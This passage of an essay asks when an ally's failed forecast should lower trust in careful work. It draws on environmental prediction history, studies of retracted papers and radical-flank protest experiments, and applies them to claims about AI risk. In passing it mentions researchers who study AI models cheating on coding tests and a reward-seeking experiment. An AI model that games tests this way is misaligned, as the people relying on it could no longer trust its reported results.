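The Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg read about Simon in *WIRED* in 1997 and, by his own account, set out with his students to prove him wrong. He came to agree with most of Simon's claims. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), he used the name "the Litany" for the familiar story that the environment is getting worse in every way, and used official statistics to argue that most trends affecting people were improving.

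Some of Lomborg's targets deserved the criticism. The biologist Norman Myers suggested in 1979 that the world might be losing 40,000 species a year, and campaigners repeated the number for decades although no measurement supported it. *The Limits to Constraint*, in the Wilson Quarterly, summarises a later essay in which Lomborg returned to *The Limits to Growth*. He pointed out that people now barely use mercury, one of the metals the book warned about, because they found better materials. He thought the book did the most harm by fixing public attention on worst cases.

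In January 2002 *Scientific American* published replies by four specialists, including Schneider and John Holdren, who had helped Ehrlich choose the metals for the bet. Holdren argued that few environmental scientists still made the claim Lomborg had refuted, that the world was running out of energy. He wrote that environmental scientists were worried about the damage done by producing and using it. In Aikin and Casey's terms, this is a complaint about a weak man. Real people had made the claim Lomborg attributed to them, but Holdren objected to treating them as representative of the field.

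A Danish committee on research misconduct ruled in 2003 that Lomborg's book was scientifically dishonest by objective standards, though it did not find that he had intended to mislead. Later that year the Danish science ministry set the ruling aside, partly because the committee had not documented the errors properly. Lomborg's supporters saw the committee's ruling as attempted censorship. If the affair reduced trust in environmental scientists, part of the loss came from how their side had responded to Lomborg rather than from old predictions.

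### Seventy-nine forecasts of catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Forecasts made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years ahead, and later ones 21 years ahead, so the predicted dates kept moving later. Rode and Fischbeck warned that people who see forecast after forecast fail may stop believing the underlying science, much of which they consider solid.

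Rode and Fischbeck collected only apocalyptic forecasts, so their list does not give the error rate of climate science. It could include only failures, because nobody would have survived to record a forecast that came true. Some of the forecasters were not scientists, such as Prince Charles, who repeatedly named a date by which the world had to act. When such a deadline passes, the forecast has not clearly failed, because the forecaster may mean that harm has become unavoidable, and nobody can yet see whether it has. Rode and Fischbeck reasonably argue that failed forecasts reduce trust, but their list contains no measurements of trust.

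People can mistake even a sober number for a prediction of doom. After governments adopted the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, many people came to believe that catastrophe would begin at that point, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. A climate advocate describes this in *Notes from the other existential risk*, and adds from experience that years of frightening messages produced a lot of denial and helplessness.

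### Party alliances and lost bills

American opinion polls suggest that failed forecasts were not the main reason environmental spending lost support. By 1990 the famines Ehrlich predicted had not happened, Simon was about to win their bet, and *Forbes* had mocked *The Limits to Growth*. Yet more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans told pollsters that year that the government should spend more on the environment. Over the next twenty years support fell sharply among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. If disappointment with past predictions had caused the fall, support should have dropped earlier and in both parties. However, these polls measured support for spending, not trust in scientists. Failed forecasts may also have given Republican politicians arguments to use once they had other reasons to turn against environmental policy.

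In the 1980s, a politician could dismiss a sweeping environmental claim and still accept a narrower one that had good evidence behind it, as Ronald Reagan did. In 1985 he declared that "there are no great limits to growth", according to The Tyee. His administration then negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously.

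*Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024) began a series of essays that trace the partisan split over environmentalism to particular political choices. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises his argument that climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. Their most important Democratic ally was Al Gore, who led congressional hearings on climate and became vice president in 1993.

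Two political defeats followed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU (British thermal unit) tax on energy. It applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, and the administration kept exempting some industries to win votes. Congress dropped the tax, and some members who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries alone. Vice President Gore then helped secure the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only rich countries' emissions, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate for a vote.

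Surveys taken around the Kyoto talks give stronger evidence of cause than most of the evidence in this history. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies public opinion, and his colleagues questioned Americans before and after the autumn of 1997, when the administration campaigned for a treaty and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it. No famous forecast failed during those months, and people seem to have taken their cue from their party.

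Heninger's account has weaknesses. In *a review of why did environmentalism become partisan*, a mock peer review of his full report, the reviewer agrees that the polarisation happened but finds little evidence that environmentalists caused it. The reviewer says Heninger reaches his conclusion by ruling out other explanations and never works out what would have happened if the movement had also courted Republicans. The reviewer suggests a clash was inevitable once governments proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies.

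### Doubt from industry

A good deal of evidence supports that rival explanation. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it closed in 2001. Conservative think tanks took money from the industry and published reports stressing that the science was uncertain and that climate policy would hurt the economy. These reports were rare before 1996 and common soon afterwards. Once Republicans controlled Congress, committees invited roughly as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify, which made scientific opinion look evenly divided when it heavily favoured one side.

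Fossil fuel companies had a motive to spread doubt whether or not earlier forecasts had failed. They attacked measured results about carbon dioxide as readily as they attacked apocalyptic books, so greater caution would not have protected climate scientists from them. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, which closes Heninger's series, calls the choices of these companies and conservative think tanks "more blameworthy" than those of environmentalists. But industry and alarmists may also have unintentionally reinforced each other, since companies can spread doubt more easily when they can quote forecasts like Ehrlich's.

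The timing fits both explanations, since the party alliances, the lost bills and the industry campaign all date from the same ten years. Comparing countries helps a little, because *The Limits to Growth* sold about 10 million copies and was read around the world, yet in much of Europe environmental policy never divided the parties as sharply as in the United States. Something particular to American politics must have mattered, whether the alliances, the strength of the fossil fuel industry, or both.

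### The Climategate emails

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone released thousands of emails stolen from the University of East Anglia. Sceptics called the affair "Climategate" and said the emails showed climate scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fabrication, although one criticised the scientists for not being open enough about their work. The affair involved no failed prediction but raised doubts about the conduct of careful researchers themselves, so its effects can be compared with the damage that loud allies are supposed to do.

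*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Anthony Leiserowitz, Edward Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from late 2008 and the start of 2010. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening had fallen from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists had fallen too. Only a minority had heard of the Climategate emails, and about half of them said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists. The loss was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

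Krosnick found a smaller effect. In his June 2010 survey, 71% of Americans said they trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, no lower than in earlier years. Only 9% both knew about the emails and believed they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The two teams asked different questions several months apart, and some of the early damage may have faded by June.

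Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered the recession, the change of government, a decline in news coverage and unusual weather as reasons for the fall in belief. Their evidence that the emails had an effect is better than timing alone, because respondents reported whether the story had changed their minds. But self-reports are flawed, because someone who never trusted climate scientists can easily say that the emails lowered their trust.

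### What the alarmist years achieved

The environmental movement had its greatest legislative success in the decades when its forecasts were most alarming. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* lists the major US environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and finds more in the 1960s to 1980s than in earlier or later decades. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States signed four more between 1989 and 2001, but the Senate never ratified them. So the forecasts of Ehrlich and others at least did not prevent success at the time.

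The predictions may have contributed to it, but the count isn't enough to tell, because Americans in those years could also see smog over Los Angeles, and in 1969 they read about a river fire in Ohio. Passell and colleagues, among the harshest critics of *The Limits to Growth*, still thought "a fair volume of propaganda" was necessary to counter years of neglect. They objected to this book because it suggested that controlling pollution was pointless unless growth stopped, which gave polluters an excuse to do nothing.

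Sometimes the loudest claim was right. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen said in connection with a Senate hearing that he was "99 percent certain" that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few publicly rebuked him. The warming continued, and their caution now looks excessive.

A warning that people acted on can also look like a false alarm to someone who forgets what they did. Countries stopped using most of the chemicals that caused the ozone hole, and the ozone layer is recovering. In Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?*, Scott Alexander describes people who notice that nobody talks about the ozone hole any more and conclude that it was never serious. The warnings about smog weren't false alarms either. American air became much cleaner, and Alexander gives much of the credit to the Clean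 Air Act.

Acid rain is a more mixed case. Sulphur dioxide from power stations makes rain acidic, and in the 1980s many people expected it to devastate forests and lakes. A federal study that cost nearly $500 million reported in 1990 that American forests were not suffering serious damage, apart from red spruce at high altitude. Its director said, "The sky is not falling, but there is a problem that needs addressing." Some scientists protested that this understated the danger, because decline can begin before anyone sees it. The same year, Congress created a permit market that cut sulphur emissions. Rain is now less acidic and many lakes are slowly recovering. Alexander concludes that the problem was partly solved, partly exaggerated and partly still there.

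Because the forest study appeared before the cuts took effect, the cuts cannot explain why it found so little damage. We can therefore say both that people had exaggerated the danger to forests and that the law later did some good. Most warnings have no such study, so anyone who wants credit for preventing a disaster needs to have said beforehand what would happen if people acted and what would happen if they did not. *The Limits to Growth* did this, at least in outline, by running its model under different policies. Ehrlich, by contrast, had said that no action could save the people he expected to starve.

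## When should a wrong ally lower trust in a careful argument?

An ally's failed forecast counts against a careful argument only if the two share something that could have made the forecast fail. They might use the same method, data or premise. They might also come from a community that passes on alarming evidence and ignores the rest. If they share only a conclusion, or a side in a political dispute, the failure is no evidence about the careful argument.

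The environmental cases include both kinds. In *The Limits to Growth*, the 21-year figure for copper and the collapse scenarios came from separate calculations, but both relied on the assumption that demand grows exponentially. Someone who rejects that assumption has a reason to doubt both results. By contrast, measurements of carbon dioxide in the air did not depend on the assumptions about crop yields behind Ehrlich's famine forecasts.

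*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013), a paper on how people should revise their beliefs, draws the same distinction for someone who has heard two reports. If the reports are independent, this person can learn that one is false and still believe the other. If the reports "stand or fall together" to some extent, one being false makes the other less reliable.

It can be hard to tell whether two people share a method. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they combine databases and want to know which ones copied from others. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) recommends looking at the mistakes. If two databases list the same wrong employer for a researcher, the entries probably have a common origin, because independent sources rarely make identical errors but may agree on the right employer simply because both are accurate. So a critic who wants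 to tie a careful researcher to a loud ally should look for unusual errors that both have made. Their shared belief that AI is dangerous proves little, since they could have reached it separately.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unreliable person's agreement is itself a reason to doubt one's own belief. Blanchard (2020), in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, argues that it sometimes is, because the other person's faults can cast doubt on the belief's truth or on how one came to hold it. Piovarchy seems unpersuaded, judging by his title, *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*. He describes the problem as a mirror image of disagreement between equals. A reliable person's disagreement gives me a reason to doubt myself, and here an unreliable person's agreement is supposed to do the same.

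An ally who would predict disaster whatever the facts were gives no information by predicting it, so their agreement should not change anyone's mind about the argument. Their agreement would be evidence against a claim only if they were wrong more often than right about that kind of question. Few forecasters are wrong that consistently, and even Ehrlich was not.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers in this example are invented.

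Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a group of researchers uses sound methods. A member of the group then makes a loud forecast. Forecasting is hard, so the forecast has a 30% chance of failing even if the group's methods are sound. If they are unsound, the chance is 80%.

Now picture 100 groups like this one, 70 sound and 30 unsound. The forecast fails in 21 of the sound groups (30% of 70) and in 24 of the unsound ones (80% of 30). That makes 45 failures, of which 21 happened in sound groups. An outsider who sees the forecast fail should therefore lower the probability that the group is sound from 0.70 to about 0.47:

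(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.47

The group has also made two quieter claims. One rests on its members' judgement, and has a 0.8 chance of being true if their methods are sound and 0.4 if they are not. The other is a claim that anyone can check, for which the chances are 0.9 and 0.85. To find how likely each claim is overall, the outsider weights the two chances by the probability that the group is sound. For the judgement claim this gives:

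before the failure: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

after the failure: 0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.4 ≈ 0.59

| Claim | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on the group's judgement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Anyone can check it | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.87 |

The judgement claim loses about nine percentage points and the checkable claim only about one. In each case the loss equals the fall in the probability of soundness multiplied by the gap between the two chances:

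(0.70 − 0.47) × (0.8 − 0.4) ≈ 0.09

(0.70 − 0.47) × (0.9 − 0.85) ≈ 0.01

A failure can therefore do little to weaken trust in a claim, either because it reveals little about the group or because the claim depends little on the group. Even the judgement claim remains more likely true than false, so a critic would be wrong to conclude from the forecast that it is false.

The result depends on how often sound groups make bad forecasts. If a loud forecast had a 70% chance of failing even in a sound group, the failure would lower the probability of soundness only to 0.67. A second failure would lower the original 0.47 to about 0.25, but only if it were a separate test. A forecaster who moves the same disaster to a later date and is wrong again for the same reason gives outsiders little new information.

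If the forecast had come true, the group's soundness would instead have risen to 0.89 and the judgement claim to 0.76. Researchers who would have welcomed that credit cannot call its failure irrelevant.

Real claims about AI fall between the two rows of the table. The estimate of 2.6% for extinction or disempowerment is close to the first row. Nobody can measure the chance that people would shut AI systems down after a near miss, so readers have to rely on the estimator's judgement. The o3 experiment is closer to the second row, but repeating it requires OpenAI's intermediate versions of the model. Until someone does, readers depend partly on the team's competence and honesty. They also depend on the team's choice of which experiments to publish, which checking one published result would not reveal.

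### One bad forecast among a hundred speakers

The worked example assumes that the outsider heard one forecast and waited to see what happened. Critics usually work backwards, searching everything a movement has said for something that turned out badly wrong.

Suppose that a movement has 100 public speakers, and that each independently has a 5% chance of making a wild claim that fails. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

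1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A critic who looks for a failed wild claim will almost certainly find one, even though 95% of the speakers can be expected never to make one. In a much worse movement, where each speaker has a 20% chance of making one, the critic is practically certain to find one. Finding one therefore hardly helps to tell the two movements apart. An outsider who was 70% confident that this was the better movement should still be 69.9% confident after learning that the critic had found an example.

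If the outsider had picked one speaker at random and found that they had made a failed wild claim, the same probability would have fallen to about 37%. How a critic found an example can therefore matter more than how bad it is. This is part of the problem with attacking a weak man. A fairer critic would choose the speakers before looking at their records, or count all the failures, which should number about five in the better movement and about twenty in the worse one.

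The calculation is only a limited defense of the group. It assumes that speakers make their mistakes independently. If all 100 speakers repeated one person's forecast, the chance of a failure would be only 5%, and a failure would count against all of them. The calculation also does little to excuse a mistake by the group's most influential member, because a critic who examines that person hasn't searched through a hundred people for the worst one. The same arithmetic applies to the successes a movement advertises, since among 100 speakers someone will probably have made a striking forecast that came true.

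### What happens to the neighbours of a retracted paper

When a journal or an author retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, other scientists face a version of this problem. They have to decide how far to trust work on the same subject by people who had no part in the retracted paper.

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted papers in biomedicine. For each one, they searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for earlier papers on closely related topics, leaving out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. They compared these related papers with the papers printed just before and after them in the same journal issues. The retracted papers lost about 69% of their yearly citations, and the related papers lost about 6%. Citations to the related papers and their journal neighbours had followed the same trend before the retraction, and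 the gap between the two groups kept growing afterwards.

Some of this pattern is what we would expect if scientists were responding to evidence. Retractions for reasons that cast no doubt on the results, such as plagiarism or a publisher's error, did not harm related papers. The papers closest in topic lost the most. Papers that had directly cited the retracted paper lost 14.8%, while older papers that it had cited gained 6.1%, perhaps because researchers went back to work they trusted more.

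The difference between fraud and honest error is harder to explain this way. When a paper's results were clearly invalid, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average if it was an honest mistake. Yet an honest mistake can be more likely than fraud to affect other research. If several laboratories unknowingly use the same contaminated cells, one laboratory's discovery of the error undermines all their results, whereas a scientist who invents data hasn't altered anyone else's.

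Azoulay and colleagues suspect that researchers avoid a tainted field partly to protect their own reputations. They found that company scientists, who probably care less about academic standing, stopped citing the retracted papers as readily as academics did but hardly reduced their citations to related papers. However, scientists may reasonably suspect that a field with one fraud has more, or that nobody could get good results there honestly. The difference may also be that company scientists do more applied work, since academics too cut their citations less to related papers that a patent had cited. The data cannot show how much of the drop in citations came from stigma and how much from what scientists learned about the field.

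Two famous frauds show that abandoning a discredited scientist's subject can be either a mistake or the right decision. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Some researchers left the field after the fraud was exposed, but they lost something by doing so, because in 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims had pointed to useful methods. Jan-Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported spectacular electronic effects in organic materials. Later work suggests that the effects are impossible in the materials he used, so people who gave up on those materials were right to do so.

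### Colleagues who had no part in the fraud

The reaction extends to people as well as topics. Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association* (2019), examined 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found scientific misconduct. They identified 856 researchers who had worked with the guilty scientists in the previous five years but had no connection to the misconduct, and compared them with past collaborators of similar scientists who had faced no accusation. Other scientists cited the 856 researchers' work 8–9% less often than the comparison group's, not counting papers written with the guilty scientists.

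That loss is surprisingly close to the one the culprits' own earlier work suffers. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that when a journal retracts one of a scientist's papers, citations to that scientist's earlier papers fall by 10% on average. Misconduct should count much more heavily against the culprit's earlier work than against a former colleague's, because people share far more habits with their earlier selves than with former colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different samples and the second included retractions for honest mistakes. But it suggests that scientists penalise the colleagues too much, or the culprits too little.

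Hussinger and Pellens consider the reaction rational for each individual but wasteful for science. A busy researcher uses reputation as a shortcut, and may assume that others who avoid someone's work know something damaging. If enough people reason this way, a small doubt can lead many of them to avoid the work. In Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), they called the result "an unwarranted and wasteful disregard of valid research findings", but they did not check whether the collaborators' papers were valid.

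### Does association predict trouble?

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, tested whether one kind of association is real evidence. He identified which of 10.5 million biomedical papers published between 2015 and 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted by January 2024, then counted how many of the 10.5 million were themselves retracted by the end of October 2026. The rate was 0.035% for papers that cited no retracted work and 0.27% for papers that cited one retracted paper.

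Much of this difference came from journals, because some publish many bad papers and papers in the same journal tend to cite each other. But when Mohasel Arjomandi compared only papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had roughly three times the odds of being retracted later. So association was still informative, but less than it first appeared.

The information is also weak. More than 99.7% of the papers with one retracted reference were not themselves retracted during the study, and 84% of the papers that were retracted had cited no retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi calls such a reference "a reason to look, not evidence of a problem". It is evidence, since it triples the odds of retraction, but those odds are so low to begin with that the paper is still very probably fine. Retractions also undercount errors, because many flawed papers stay in print,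 and the study followed papers for less than three years.

Review articles are an exception. They made up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, yet only about 0.1% of these reviews were later retracted. A review has to discuss the literature on its subject, including the bad papers, but it can do so without relying on any single result. Similarly, an alignment researcher can cite *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to explain why people worry about superintelligence without relying on the book's claims. But if the researcher borrows a probability from the book, their own argument may be wrong if that probability is wrong.

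### The case for guilt by association

Most people cannot follow the advice to judge each argument separately, because they lack the time or training to examine an experiment on reward-seeking, or research in medicine, economics or climate science. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked which experts people should trust, and most people answer that question instead of working out which argument is right. *Wiser together* (2025), a paper on reputation, points out that relying on better-informed people is often wiser than checking everything oneself.

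For an outsider in this position, almost every claim belongs in the first row of the table, because someone who will never check a claim has to take it on trust, even if anyone could check it. The wider group's record is one of the few things the outsider can observe, and it would be foolish to ignore it. A reader with one free evening can also reasonably spend it on a group with a better record. But choosing not to read an argument is different from concluding that it is false, and a policymaker or funder who has to act on the argument can usually pay someone to check it.

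The outsider can also look at how careful researchers respond to an ally's mistakes. If they hear an ally make an indefensible claim and say nothing, they may agree with it, fail to see what is wrong with it, or care more about the cause than about accuracy. Any of these would be a reason to trust their other work less. This argument is stronger than guilt by association because it concerns the researchers' own conduct.

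The invented example can include whether the group's members criticise the error. After the failed forecast, the group had a 0.47 chance of being sound. Suppose members of a sound group would let such an error pass without public criticism half the time, and members of an unsound group 90% of the time. Silence then lowers the probability that the group is sound to about 0.33. If members publicly criticise the forecast, the probability rises to about 0.81, higher than before the forecast failed.

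*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found something similar among scientists. It followed the earlier work of 1,737 scientists who each had one retracted paper. When someone else had reported the problem, their earlier papers lost 6.9% of their yearly citations on average, and 12.5% after five or more years. When the scientists had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no measurable loss. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations in both cases, so readers had noticed the errors. Lu and colleagues caution that self-reported errors may be more innocent. These scientists were also correcting their own work, and it is less clear that people give the same credit for correcting an ally.

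A group's silence about an ally's wrong claim is evidence against the group only if a sound group would probably have spoken up and the outsider would probably have heard it. Someone who studies why models cheat on coding tests may have no expertise in forecasting and no reason to comment on an ally's forecast. Criticism also tends to reach fewer people than the claim it answers. Someone who knows only the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may not know that Bentham's Bulldog disputes it. Schneider's correction of his own cooling paper did not stop people from citing the cooling scare against climate scientists.

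Fear can also keep people quiet. Hussinger and Pellens point out that scientists have little incentive to expose a collaborator's misconduct if their colleagues will then suspect them too. The same could happen in a movement whose critics hold every admitted error against all its members. Honest researchers would then have as much reason to stay silent as dishonest ones, so outsiders could learn very little from their silence.

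## Do radical allies help or hurt moderate ones?

Most social movements contain groups that go further than the rest, which sociologists call radical flanks. The radical flank effect is the change, up or down, that such a group causes in support for the movement's moderate groups. In experiments, radicals who used disruptive or violent methods usually lost support themselves, while support for the moderates beside them rose slightly or stayed the same. But these experiments measured how people feel about protest groups, so they give only indirect evidence about whether people believe a careful scientist less after an ally has exaggerated.

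### Haines and the civil rights movement

In 1975 Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable by comparison. Herbert Haines made the first systematic study of the effect in the 1980s, to test the common belief that militant Black activists had provoked a white backlash and so harmed the moderate civil rights organisations.

Haines measured the radicals' effect on moderates by comparing the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. They ranged from the cautious National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical of the seven. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, whereas a backlash should have reduced their donations. The income of the two most radical organisations generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped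 the moderates raise money. He also pointed out that the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 met long-standing demands of the moderate groups and passed when many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual methods.

Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990) recommended Haines's book but listed serious gaps in it. In the book, 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also had no income data for the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although he argued that their growing appeal had made the moderates more acceptable. Even complete figures would have left it uncertain why donations rose, since donors may have given more simply because the whole movement had become famous.

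### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose one climate group holds peaceful marches and another smashes the windows of oil companies. Someone who reads about both may compare the two groups and find the marchers more reasonable than they would have seemed on their own. Psychologists call this contrast, and it produces a positive radical flank effect. Or the reader may form a single impression of "climate activists", and the broken windows will make the marchers look worse too. This is assimilation, or guilt by association, and it produces a negative radical flank effect. Both can happen in the same audience, so a survey may find no change because the two reactions cancel out.

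Groups can be radical in their agenda (what they say and demand) or in their tactics (how they act to get it). Haines's encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how outside audiences see it, and lists objectives and rhetoric alongside tactics. By that definition, a scientist who makes wild forecasts could be a radical flank without using radical tactics such as blocking roads. Most early studies could not show whether agenda or tactics mattered more, because radical groups tend to have both extreme demands and extreme methods.

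### Tactics and agendas in two experiments

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes an experiment that varied agenda and tactics separately. The experiment also avoided a problem with historical cases, where a moderate group's success can be a cause of radical tactics rather than a result of them. A group may turn to violence because a moderate rival is already winning all the attention.

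In the first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online read about two animal rights groups. The first group came in four versions. It wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals for food, and it used either peaceful marches and teach-ins or much rougher methods, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. Participants then read about a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations with singing and speeches. Everyone read the same description of this second group, so any difference in how people rated it must have come from what they had read about the first.

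The second experiment had 1,656 participants and used two climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to stop all fossil fuel use within a year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The other group was moderate, and it lobbied governments, organised petitions and held peaceful demonstrations.

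This is how support for the moderate group changed. The agenda figures are averages of the means that Simpson and colleagues published for each version.

| What changed in the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to radical tactics | 5.01 → 5.25 | 69.3 → 73.2 |
| Moderate to radical agenda | 5.11 → 5.15 | 71.0 → 71.5 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments. They also raised people's stated willingness to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions, from 48.9 to 53.1. The gains were small, about 0.14 standard deviations for support. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

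The reason seems to be contrast. Next to a violent group, the moderate climate group's tactics looked less radical (14.9 out of 100 instead of 19.1), and people said they identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues think this identification led to the extra support, but they admit they only measured it, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

A radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first, people identified slightly more with the moderate group when the other group had a radical agenda, but this did not happen in the second. Participants had certainly noticed the agenda, since in the animal rights experiment it cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger fall than radical tactics caused. By a rough calculation from the published climate figures, the agenda's effect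 on the moderates was between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from a group's actions than from its mission statement, since groups word their statements to make a good impression. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (2007), Olzak and Ryo found a related difference between the tactics and goals of civil rights organisations. A wider range of tactics made the movement more likely to get the policies it wanted, while a wider range of goals led to more protests.

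Another possible explanation for the agenda result is that radical agendas help moderates in the same way radical tactics do, but less. Participants rated the two kinds of climate tactics 46 points apart in radicalness, but the two agendas only 26 points apart. If the moderates' gain is proportional to that gap, a radical agenda should have given them about 2 points, an effect the data cannot rule out.

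The design also favoured contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. Simpson and colleagues think assimilation might outweigh contrast if more time passed, because by then a reader may have absorbed the radicals into a general impression of the movement.

### What the radicals lose, and whether the cause loses too

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had found similar losses in all six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which covered movements for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. In five of the six, support for the movement's central cause also fell.

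Extreme protests can put off even people who agree with the protesters. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021), an article for Stanford's business school, describes how conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals towards protesters who held up carloads of Trump supporters. Activists did not seem to expect this. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme methods, which they thought would make their cause more popular.

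In the largest of these experiments, a representative sample of 8,001 French adults saw either no protest or one of four climate protests, which ranged from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, the extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme protests.

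Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in the UK. Participants in both thought worse of activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint than of activists who held a peaceful rally. But in the British experiment, the people who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

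The French and British results may be compatible, because concern about a problem is different from support for a particular remedy. Clara Vandeweerdt's research, reported by the University of Copenhagen (2025), found that people generally ranked climate change as a more important issue after seeing coverage of disruptive protests. But it also found that people who saw activists block a road to oppose new Danish motorways became slightly more likely to support the motorways.

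### Later tests of the effect on moderates

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments at about the same time as Simpson's team, without knowing their results. In the first, 485 British participants read an invented news story about two student groups protesting because their university had cut back on green food. When one group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the other, peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. This gain of 0.50 standard deviations was more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found.

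In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about two groups opposed to fracking. This time, support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83 when the other group was radical, a gain small enough to be chance, although it was significant among people who cared strongly about the environment. The comparison mainly hurt the radicals, whose support was 1.91 when the other group was peaceful and 2.70 when it was also violent, even though the description of the radicals was the same. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have differed because the fracking story said the groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have made the moderates look less separate from the radicals.

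The large British gain has not held up well. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the student-group experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. A sample of that size should usually detect an effect of 0.50 but could easily miss one of 0.14, which takes about 1,600 people to detect reliably. The French experiment is a more serious challenge because it was much larger, and it also found no evidence that extreme protests helped a more moderate climate group. If its 8,001 participants were split about evenly among the five conditions, it should almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.14. Either the effect is smaller than that, or it depends on the country or on how researchers present the groups.

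A real protest gave some evidence on the other side. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blockading the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after it began (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*). YouGov asked them about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reported that as people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, they also identified more with Friends of the Earth and supported it more.

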